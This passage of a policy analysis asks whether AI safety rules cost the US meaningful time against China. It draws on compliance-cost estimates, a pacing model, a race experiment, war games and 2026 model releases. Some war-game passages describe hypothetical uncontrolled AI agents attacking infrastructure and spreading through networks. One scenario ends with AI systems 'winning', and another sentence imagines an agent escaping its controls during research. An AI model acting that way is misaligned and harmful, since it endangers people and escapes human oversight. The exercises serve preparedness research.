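The 1% is harder to defend, because it comes from informal conversations and treats delay as an expense. A company can pay for extra testers out of a larger budget, but it can't pay to shorten a mandatory waiting period. If a law requires 30 days of government testing before release, the release comes up to 30 days later, however many chips the company owns. Such rules need a separate estimate in days.

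Some rules may even save time. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A rival that stole the weights could erase the lead at once, so a rule that prevented one theft would save far more time than developers spent complying with it.

Chip exports affect the American lead far more than any of these rules. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. By the same conversion as before, a fall in the overall ratio from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Repealing a disclosure law would save only days, so a government that did this to stay ahead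 while approving such sales would lose far more time than it gained.

### How light rules could add up

Alexander himself raises the main objection, that his cost estimate could be ten times too low and that there could be ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply total costs by 2.6 and cut a tenfold advantage to 3.9-fold. With the eight-month lead and the five-to-one ratio, they would shorten the lead by nearly five months.

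The reasons to expect such a build-up come from other industries. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist, and that governments have a poor record of predicting which rules a new technology will need. They give the example of nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably kept a cheap and clean source of energy from spreading.

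*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the case against regulation but collects much of the evidence for that case. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. In one survey, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many dropped mortgage products. Regulation may also drive investment elsewhere. OpenAI told the British government that money for AI infrastructure would flow to places whose rules encourage development. In a survey by Tech Nation, an industry group, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

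This evidence fits frontier AI only loosely. Compliance costs hurt small banks because they have little revenue to spread the costs over, whereas the state frontier laws mainly bind a few very large companies. Founders who are considering a move may never leave, and OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules. The concern that rules are hard to change is more serious, because later rules could build on current ones and raise the 1% to 10%. But AI rules have so far been fairly easy to undo or delay. Biden's order was revoked, and the European Union postponed its high-risk rules.

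Winter and Bullock favour light rules. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. They consider audits a somewhat heavier burden, but still a fairly small one if auditors protect trade secrets.

### Testing before release

How much a testing rule slows a developer depends on how long the tests take and whether the developer has to wait for the result. In China, a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023, according to Abiri. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to provide.

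American drug regulation shows a similar change. The median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. The reform let the regulator charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and later laws added faster procedures. A government worried about delay can therefore spend money on its testing centre instead of dropping the tests.

Delaying a model's release also sets its developer back less than delaying its development by the same amount. While a finished model waits for approval, the developer loses revenue and users, but it can normally keep using the model internally and start training the next one.

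### Rules that limit the pace

A pacing rule directly restricts how fast companies may develop stronger models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models the effect of such a rule on a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months without a pacing rule, and in 69 months if each lab faces the same limit on the share of computing power it may spend on capability research.

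Each lab chooses its research share, while safety research stays at 5% of its computing power and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's odds. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

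Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means more months of exposure to the systems that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in accumulated risk from one extra month the "value of a month". A lab accepts another month of delay only if that value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much speed affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it. The rest reflects impatience and the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

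A common rule has a hurdle of only 0.25% because it counts the danger to every lab and slows all three together, so none falls behind. The best common rule cuts the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%. Takeoff lasts only about four times as long, because computing power doubles every six months and labs that slow down have far more of it when they reach the later stages. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

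These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. Of the two takeoff times, then, the 69 months is a result of the model and the 18 months is an assumption. The 75% is far above the medians in surveys of AI researchers. If racing carries a 25% risk, the best common research share is 0.72%, and takeoff lasts about 48 months by the model's timing formula. If the risk is below roughly 12%, no value of κ makes racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on research.

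Audits alone don't slow the labs in this model, because each lab still gains as much from arriving early. That applies to the White House Accord, which calls for audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan tests a much stronger measure, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. The labs respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common pacing rule, it would fall to 4.1%. If only one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57%.

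The model leaves out the days a company might spend waiting for an auditor, but it suggests that a government would gain little speed by abolishing audits, because they weren't holding back research.

The table compares the rules with an eight-month lead. Its first two rows use Alexander's costs and a five-to-one computing advantage.

| Rule | Time cost | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
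| Disclosure, incident reports and company testing | 1 to 2 days | under 1% |
| The same, plus outside audits and chip location checks | about 3 days | about 1% |
| Compulsory 30-day testing before release | up to 30 days, release only | up to 12% |
| Approval as slow as ERNIE Bot's | about 6 months, release only | 75% |
| Gan's common pacing rule, with delay capped at 12 months | 12 months | 150% |
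| Gan's common pacing rule, with no cap | 51 months | over 600% |

Gan's model doesn't include foreign competitors. If American labs alone obeyed the rule and Chinese labs kept their pace, even the capped version would more than erase the American lead.

### Whether the extra speed brings security

Saving time helps a government only if developing frontier AI sooner makes the country safer, and Abiri argues that it does not. In Abiri's account, giving up oversight for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules cause significant delay, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

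Abiri argues that a lead would not last, citing a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, despite far greater American investment. The Next Web (2026) reports that the gap remained below three percentage points in 2026. Capabilities spread through published models, researchers who change employers, theft and falling costs. A country that drops its safeguards may therefore gain a few months before its rivals have the same dangerous capabilities, and it would then have fewer defences against engineered pathogens, mass disinformation or loss of control.

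The evidence on delay is weaker. Faster drug reviews show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a badly funded one, but they don't show that review is faster than no review. A small gap in users' ratings can also correspond to a larger gap in time, since CAISI found a lag of eight months on tests that included non-public ones.

The best reply to Abiri is that even a short-lived lead can improve safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they need a large lead to give them "breathing room". On this view, the lead only has to exist when the most dangerous systems arrive, so that developers can use the time to make them safe. Winter and Bullock add that restraint in democracies might not reduce the long-term risk at all, because authoritarian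 states would continue the research.

This reply gives a government good reason to guard its lead and avoid a pacing rule that rivals ignore, but not to repeal disclosure rules. Repealing them would add at most about three days to that lead and deprive officials of information they need to decide when to slow down.

### A working rule

The weaker the existing rules are, the more symbolic it is to relax them. If a future rule limited the pace of development, a stricter limit would make a government more tempted to drop it.

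A government can still be likely to relax safety rules when doing so would save little time. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But the federal government had almost no binding safety rules to remove, and the state rules delayed development by only days. When a government repeals a rule that causes so little delay, an analyst should look for motives other than speed, such as industry lobbying or a dispute over who gets to regulate.

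The foreign threat would be a real reason to relax a pacing rule, and a comfortable lead might not keep the rule in place. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer.

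## How people react to falling behind in experiments and war games

The race models predict that a player will cut safety if its rival does, or if its lead shrinks. Researchers have tested this in experiments, where volunteers play a simplified race for money, and in war games, where officials and experts act out a crisis. An experiment yields thousands of decisions, but by ordinary people with little at stake. Some war game players have held senior government posts, though a whole session may produce only one recommendation.

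### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company with the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

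Players also earned a little in each round. They got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

At the end of the race, only the winner could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. The chance fell in proportion to how often the winner had played Safe. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

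The table shows what a player could expect to earn, in units, if both players made the same choice in every round. It uses the experiment's payoff formulas and the expected length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

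At 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game resembles a trust dilemma because each player does best by matching the other's choice.

Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which made occasional Unsafe moves very attractive. Against a rival who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that move carried only about a 7% risk of a setback and raised expected earnings from 59 units to about 103. Luck did not affect who finished first, so the experiment corresponds to a race with very high decisiveness. In the models, the temptation to cut safety is strongest in such races.

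### Higher risk did not make players safer

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure this appetite, they first asked everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

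The results supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. A winner who chose Unsafe that often had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a one-in-two chance in the 90% group. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how they played in the race either.

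The group with a maximum risk of 10% played Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups is barely significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics. (By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.)

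This fits poorly with the race models, in which a large rise in the added risk should strongly discourage racing. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. If they imitate strongly, Unsafe play falls almost to zero at 90% risk. The best strategy there is to open with Safe and then copy the rival, because against a reckless opponent this keeps the player half a step behind and never exposed to the setback. Real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model fits their choices best when imitation is very weak and strategies often change at random, so differences in earnings explain little of what people did.

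### Players followed a reckless rival

After the main hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings need more caution, because when researchers try many comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In the simpler version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival's Unsafe move, which corresponds to a 70% chance instead of 50%. A fuller version lets the effects of earlier moves and race position depend on each other. There, the chance rises from 50% to about 65% for a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race. Both results are highly statistically significant.

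The effect is smaller in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the same player's chance rises from 50% to only 57%, and the result narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout, rather than from one player reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading their estimates as cause and effect, since each move depends on the whole history of the race.

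Players who began with Unsafe also had about a third higher odds of choosing it later, although this result too is not statistically significant once the analysis includes the previous round's moves.

These results fit the race models better than the results on risk do. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state's choice changes most when it learns that its rival is racing. The experiment suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct, but less than those formulas imply.

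### The evidence on falling behind is weak

The experiment's title suggests a stronger result about falling behind than the data support. The estimates below come from adding up the coefficients in the fullest analysis, for a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe in a level race.

| Moves in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 57% |
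| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% |

Falling behind made players noticeably more likely to play Unsafe only when both players had played Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were behind were less likely to do it again than those who were ahead.

Even the 57% figure depends on how the data are analyzed. The coefficient behind it is just significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each player's opening move and not significant (p = 0.11) when it excludes that move. It also narrowly misses significance in the preregistered type of analysis (p = 0.064). In the simpler versions, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, the sign reverses and players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

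The game's rules are another possible explanation, separate from fear of losing. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without risking one and earn an extra 1.4 units per round, about 3 pence. A government that falls behind in AI lacks this protection, because an accident in its own laboratories would hurt it whether or not it was winning.

The comparison with governments is also limited because each player's risk was private. In most of the race models a catastrophe harms everyone, but in this experiment a winner's setback didn't harm the loser. Shared risk might have made players more careful, since their choices would have endangered someone else. It might also have made them less careful after a rival's Unsafe move, because they would already have been in danger. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

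The small stakes probably matter as well, since someone who gambles with a £2 prize may be much more cautious about a national disaster. The players, whose average age was 28, also decided alone within two minutes, while a cabinet has advisers and more time. A cabinet also answers to voters and companies, which may push it toward more or less risk.

### War games between rival teams

War games can include some of what the experiment left out. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise, teams act as the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams respond to one another, so a move by one side can lead to escalation. Facilitators ran 43 of these games over four years. They found that races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard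 to align with those of their governments.

This agrees with the models, but the evidence is mostly facilitators' impressions. Facilitators also help decide what happens after each move, so if they believe races are dangerous, races in the game will tend to end badly. The games are therefore better evidence of what players choose than of how a race would end.

Assigned roles can also decide the result. In one exercise run with the AI Futures Project's game, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and humans won easily. In another, they gave the same qualities to China while the other players acted roughly as expected, and the AI systems won easily. Comparing the two gives some indication of how much leverage each country has in the game, but not of how worried either government really is. About 25 tabletop exercises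 also informed *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Its story of a race is partly a product of such games, so it isn't separate evidence.

### A Chinese crash programme in Washington

The research institute RAND runs the largest published series of exercises on advanced AI. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, according to Girven, a member of the team. It has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

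A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They act as senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their "staff" have prepared, and recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

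In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the race models, six times. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players often wanted to invest more money and relax energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. None of these steps relaxes AI safety rules, so a government can meet even a strong demand for speed after a foreign shock without changing those rules. But players who thought that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. In a real government, those procedures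 could include safety reviews.

The players disagreed about what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. All of them had received the same news. They disagreed because they judged the prize and the danger (W and C in the race models) differently.

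Players also had to judge whether China could meet its 12-month deadline and whether the American company had really built AGI. A government with good technical staff might therefore respond less strongly to an exaggerated claim, or more strongly to a true one that others dismissed.

### Attacks, accidents and misuse

Most of the other published exercises introduce an accident or an attack, so they are more useful for studying counter-triggers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the RAND series, describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

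The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they thought China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they thought AI agents had acted on their own, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. A loss-of-control incident could therefore lead to negotiation or a military crisis with a rival, depending on what intelligence agencies concluded in the first few days.

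The players wanted to take some measures whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. In all four sessions, they also looked for ways to shut down infected systems and found that the government had little ability to do so. These responses point towards tighter control of AI, although a group that blamed China might also have wanted faster military development.

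In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone uses AI to create a virus that causes a pandemic. The capabilities proposed in those exercises included monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, better biological early-warning systems and stronger intelligence work (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). As in Robot Insurgency, the danger led players to ask for more information and oversight.

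*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which European officials faced a harder choice. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

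In the first turn, the government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but doing so meant admitting failure and damaging a company it had promoted as a national asset. It also could not independently evaluate the model, so it had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. The downloadable model then removed the government's leverage over the first developer. Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks to find weaknesses.

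The exercise shows how speeding up AI development can make a government more likely to relax regulation later. A state that has invested in a developer has a financial and political reason not to enforce rules against it, even if no foreign rival has gained ground. Choosing not to enforce them for that reason could count as a deliberate omission.

### From players to cabinets

RAND chose its players for their experience, but many had never sat in a real cabinet meeting. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The last session had only officials, while the third had one official among 12 players. RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A real cabinet would include ministers who had never thought about loss of control and might be slower to take it seriously.

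The format also influences the answers. The facilitator leads the discussion and the organisers write the options, so players are more likely to discuss the measures listed. The European exercises were based on the *International AI Safety Report* and meant to help officials deal with AI risks, which probably drew attention to safety. Nobody plays the Chinese government in the RAND sessions, so players don't see whether Beijing would respond to an offer with restraint or with a crash programme of its own. And no company threatens to move abroad or stop funding a politician's campaign.

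An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that war games are valuable for showing how players reach their decisions as well as what they decide. Players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. Two Moonshots is useful in this way because it showed why players disagreed. Girven likewise says the RAND series aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

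The exercises also include too few sessions to support a forecast. Even if none of the six Two Moonshots groups had proposed loosening a safety rule, and those groups were a random sample of real cabinets, the true share of cabinets that would propose it could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. An analyst can use the exercises to decide which beliefs to look for in a government, but should take the starting probability from what governments have done.

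## Judging technical breakthroughs as triggers

A technical breakthrough can lead a government to relax its safety rules in four ways. A foreign rival may suddenly catch up, or domestic companies may find a way to develop AI much faster. Training may become so cheap, or strong models so freely available, that the rules look unenforceable. An apparent advance in safety may make the rules look unnecessary. Each kind of breakthrough can also lead to stricter rules, depending on what officials conclude from it.

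### A rival's leap

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 matched the best American models, and it cost far less to use. R1 probably didn't lead the United States to drop its main federal AI safety order, because the president revoked the order the same day.

| January 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's safety order. |
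| 21 | Trump announces a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. |
| 23 | Trump signs a new AI order, which tells agencies to review what they did under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. |
| 27 | US technology shares fall sharply. Trump responds to DeepSeek in public. |

R1 did not cause the revocation. The Republican Party had promised it in its July 2024 platform, and Trump signed it the day R1 was released. R1's influence on the order of 23 January is slightly harder to rule out, because that order came three days after the release. But officials in Washington seem to have grasped R1's importance only when investors did, on 27 January. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% that day, losing some $560 billion in value, according to The Washington Times (2025). Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" the same day, and Meyer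 (2025) wrote the next day that the administration appeared to have been blindsided.

Also on 27 January, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. He was using the shock to defend a decision made a week earlier. An analyst who relied on such statements would mistakenly treat the breakthrough as a cause of the decision.

R1 could have influenced what came later. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. News reports said the administration planned to gut the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI). Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* notes that DeepSeek had made world leaders think more about competition with China. However, the planned firings also covered staff of the programme to expand American chip production,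 which a government alarmed by China would have reason to protect. General cost-cutting explains firings at both better than R1 does.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is a cleaner test because Washington noticed it at once. People drew different lessons from it. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about regulation. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a congressional investigation.

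The government's response targeted China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a White House office promised to investigate Moonshot, and possibly sanction it, for "distilling" Anthropic's models, according to Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. None of these steps relaxed a safety rule for American developers.

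The accusation of copying matters for forecasting because it changes which remedy makes sense. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, faster American development also gives Chinese companies better models to copy. Tighter security at American companies, which a government could make compulsory, would then be more useful. Officials are therefore more likely to tighten rules after a rival's leap if they attribute it to copying, and more likely to relax them if they attribute it to the rival's own speed.

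### How large the American lead looks

In June 2026 Sacks said that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could end this lead (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was no longer "AI czar" but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. His estimate agrees with independent ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months also falls within Sacks's range.

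The lead Sacks described was ordinary by the standards of the previous three years. He and his opponents could agree on its size and still disagree about regulation, because they disagree about how much the rules delay development.

Other measures suggest that the gap has shrunk. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Bloomberg Intelligence said in October that the best Chinese models scored 3% below their American rivals, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The comparison used a public test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

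Less than two months later, a different index gave a very different result. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored the best Chinese model at 47, 28% below the best American one at 65. The firm had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores slightly. Ahmed attributes China's difficulties partly to new American limits on renting chips abroad and partly to better defences against distillation.

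The percentage gap between two models' test scores is a poor guide to how many months ahead one of them is. When leading models approach the top of a test, their scores bunch together even if one is months ahead, and a newer, harder test spreads them out again. Politicians can therefore find a figure to support either the claim that the lead is vanishing or the claim that it is safe, so it is useful to record which figure officials repeat.

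A rival's advance also tends to look largest just after it happens. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new models. A president can sign an order while the alarm lasts, but if a legislature needs six months to pass a bill, the alarm may have faded by then unless another foreign model has revived it.

Perceptions of the lead also depend on things other than models. Qian writes that people in Washington cite China's electricity supply, engineers and data as signs that it is about to pull ahead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it does not have enough advanced chips to turn that power into frontier models. And of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian concludes that the fear of losing is partly psychological,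 in which case a better benchmark result would not remove it.

### A leap at home

Domestic companies can also change how a government weighs AI regulation by finding a way to develop AI much faster. The most important candidate is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Each model would help build the next one sooner. If AI systems could do this without people, the process would be called "recursive self-improvement".

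The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

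The estimate is based partly on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses internally. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers this figure uncertain too. People still run the research, and METR found that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

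Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

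An example shows why the finding can support either sprinting or slowing down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China. If American companies double their pace for a year while Chinese companies keep theirs, the Americans make 24 months of progress at the old rate and the Chinese make 12, so the lead grows to 19 months. It would grow to about 11 months if the Americans worked at 1.3 times their old pace, and to 31 months at three times.

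If Chinese companies also double their pace, they will still be behind by what used to be seven months of progress, but they will be able to cover it in three and a half. The American lead will have halved in time, although the gap in capability is unchanged. An official who expects the method to stay with American companies will see a chance to escape the competition, while one who expects it to spread will see a shrinking lead and both countries moving into danger faster.

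Even a growing lead can support restraint. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. By that reasoning, a 19-month lead would allow a much longer slowdown than a seven-month lead. But some of those who favour a slowdown want to get further ahead first. Qian lists recursive self-improvement as one way to do this, so a government that followed this plan would speed up the process it meant to slow.

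The safety case for slowing down begins with the concern, described by Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that each development cycle leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They took these positions almost two months before METR published its report, so the report gave both sides new material but did not start the dispute.

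A domestic breakthrough would less clearly lead a government to relax regulation. Anthropic had not released the models behind its speed-up, so pre-release testing would do little to slow their internal use. A government that wanted faster development would gain more by accelerating it with chips and electricity than by relaxing testing rules. One that wanted to slow development would need a new rule for internal use. Relaxation becomes likely only if such a rule, or one limiting the pace of development, already exists.

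A domestic leap is most likely to produce stricter rules when it comes with visible evidence of danger, such as an AI agent that escapes its controls while doing research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a similar effect in 2026 because of its skill at hacking. Fear of theft would also make stricter rules more likely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If the details are that valuable, a government has a reason to regulate how companies guard them.

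### Cheaper training and open models

Frontier safety rules work only if the government can identify the developer and the developer can control the model. Training with less computing power undermines the first condition. The Illinois law, for example, has a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor. If another company made the same gain, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 0.8 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the law.

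Lawmakers could lower the threshold, regulate models according to what they can do, or decide that the law no longer works and repeal it. But the largest companies have good reason to spend the savings on an even stronger model, which would keep them above the threshold. Cheaper training mostly lets smaller and foreign developers avoid the rule. Unless the smaller developers' models are just as dangerous as those of the largest companies, this doesn't weaken the case for applying the rule to the largest companies.

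The second condition fails when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run and alter the model and the company can't recall it. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. An American company could argue that a rule against releasing a dangerous capability only delays it by four months, until a foreign company publishes an open-weight model that has it.

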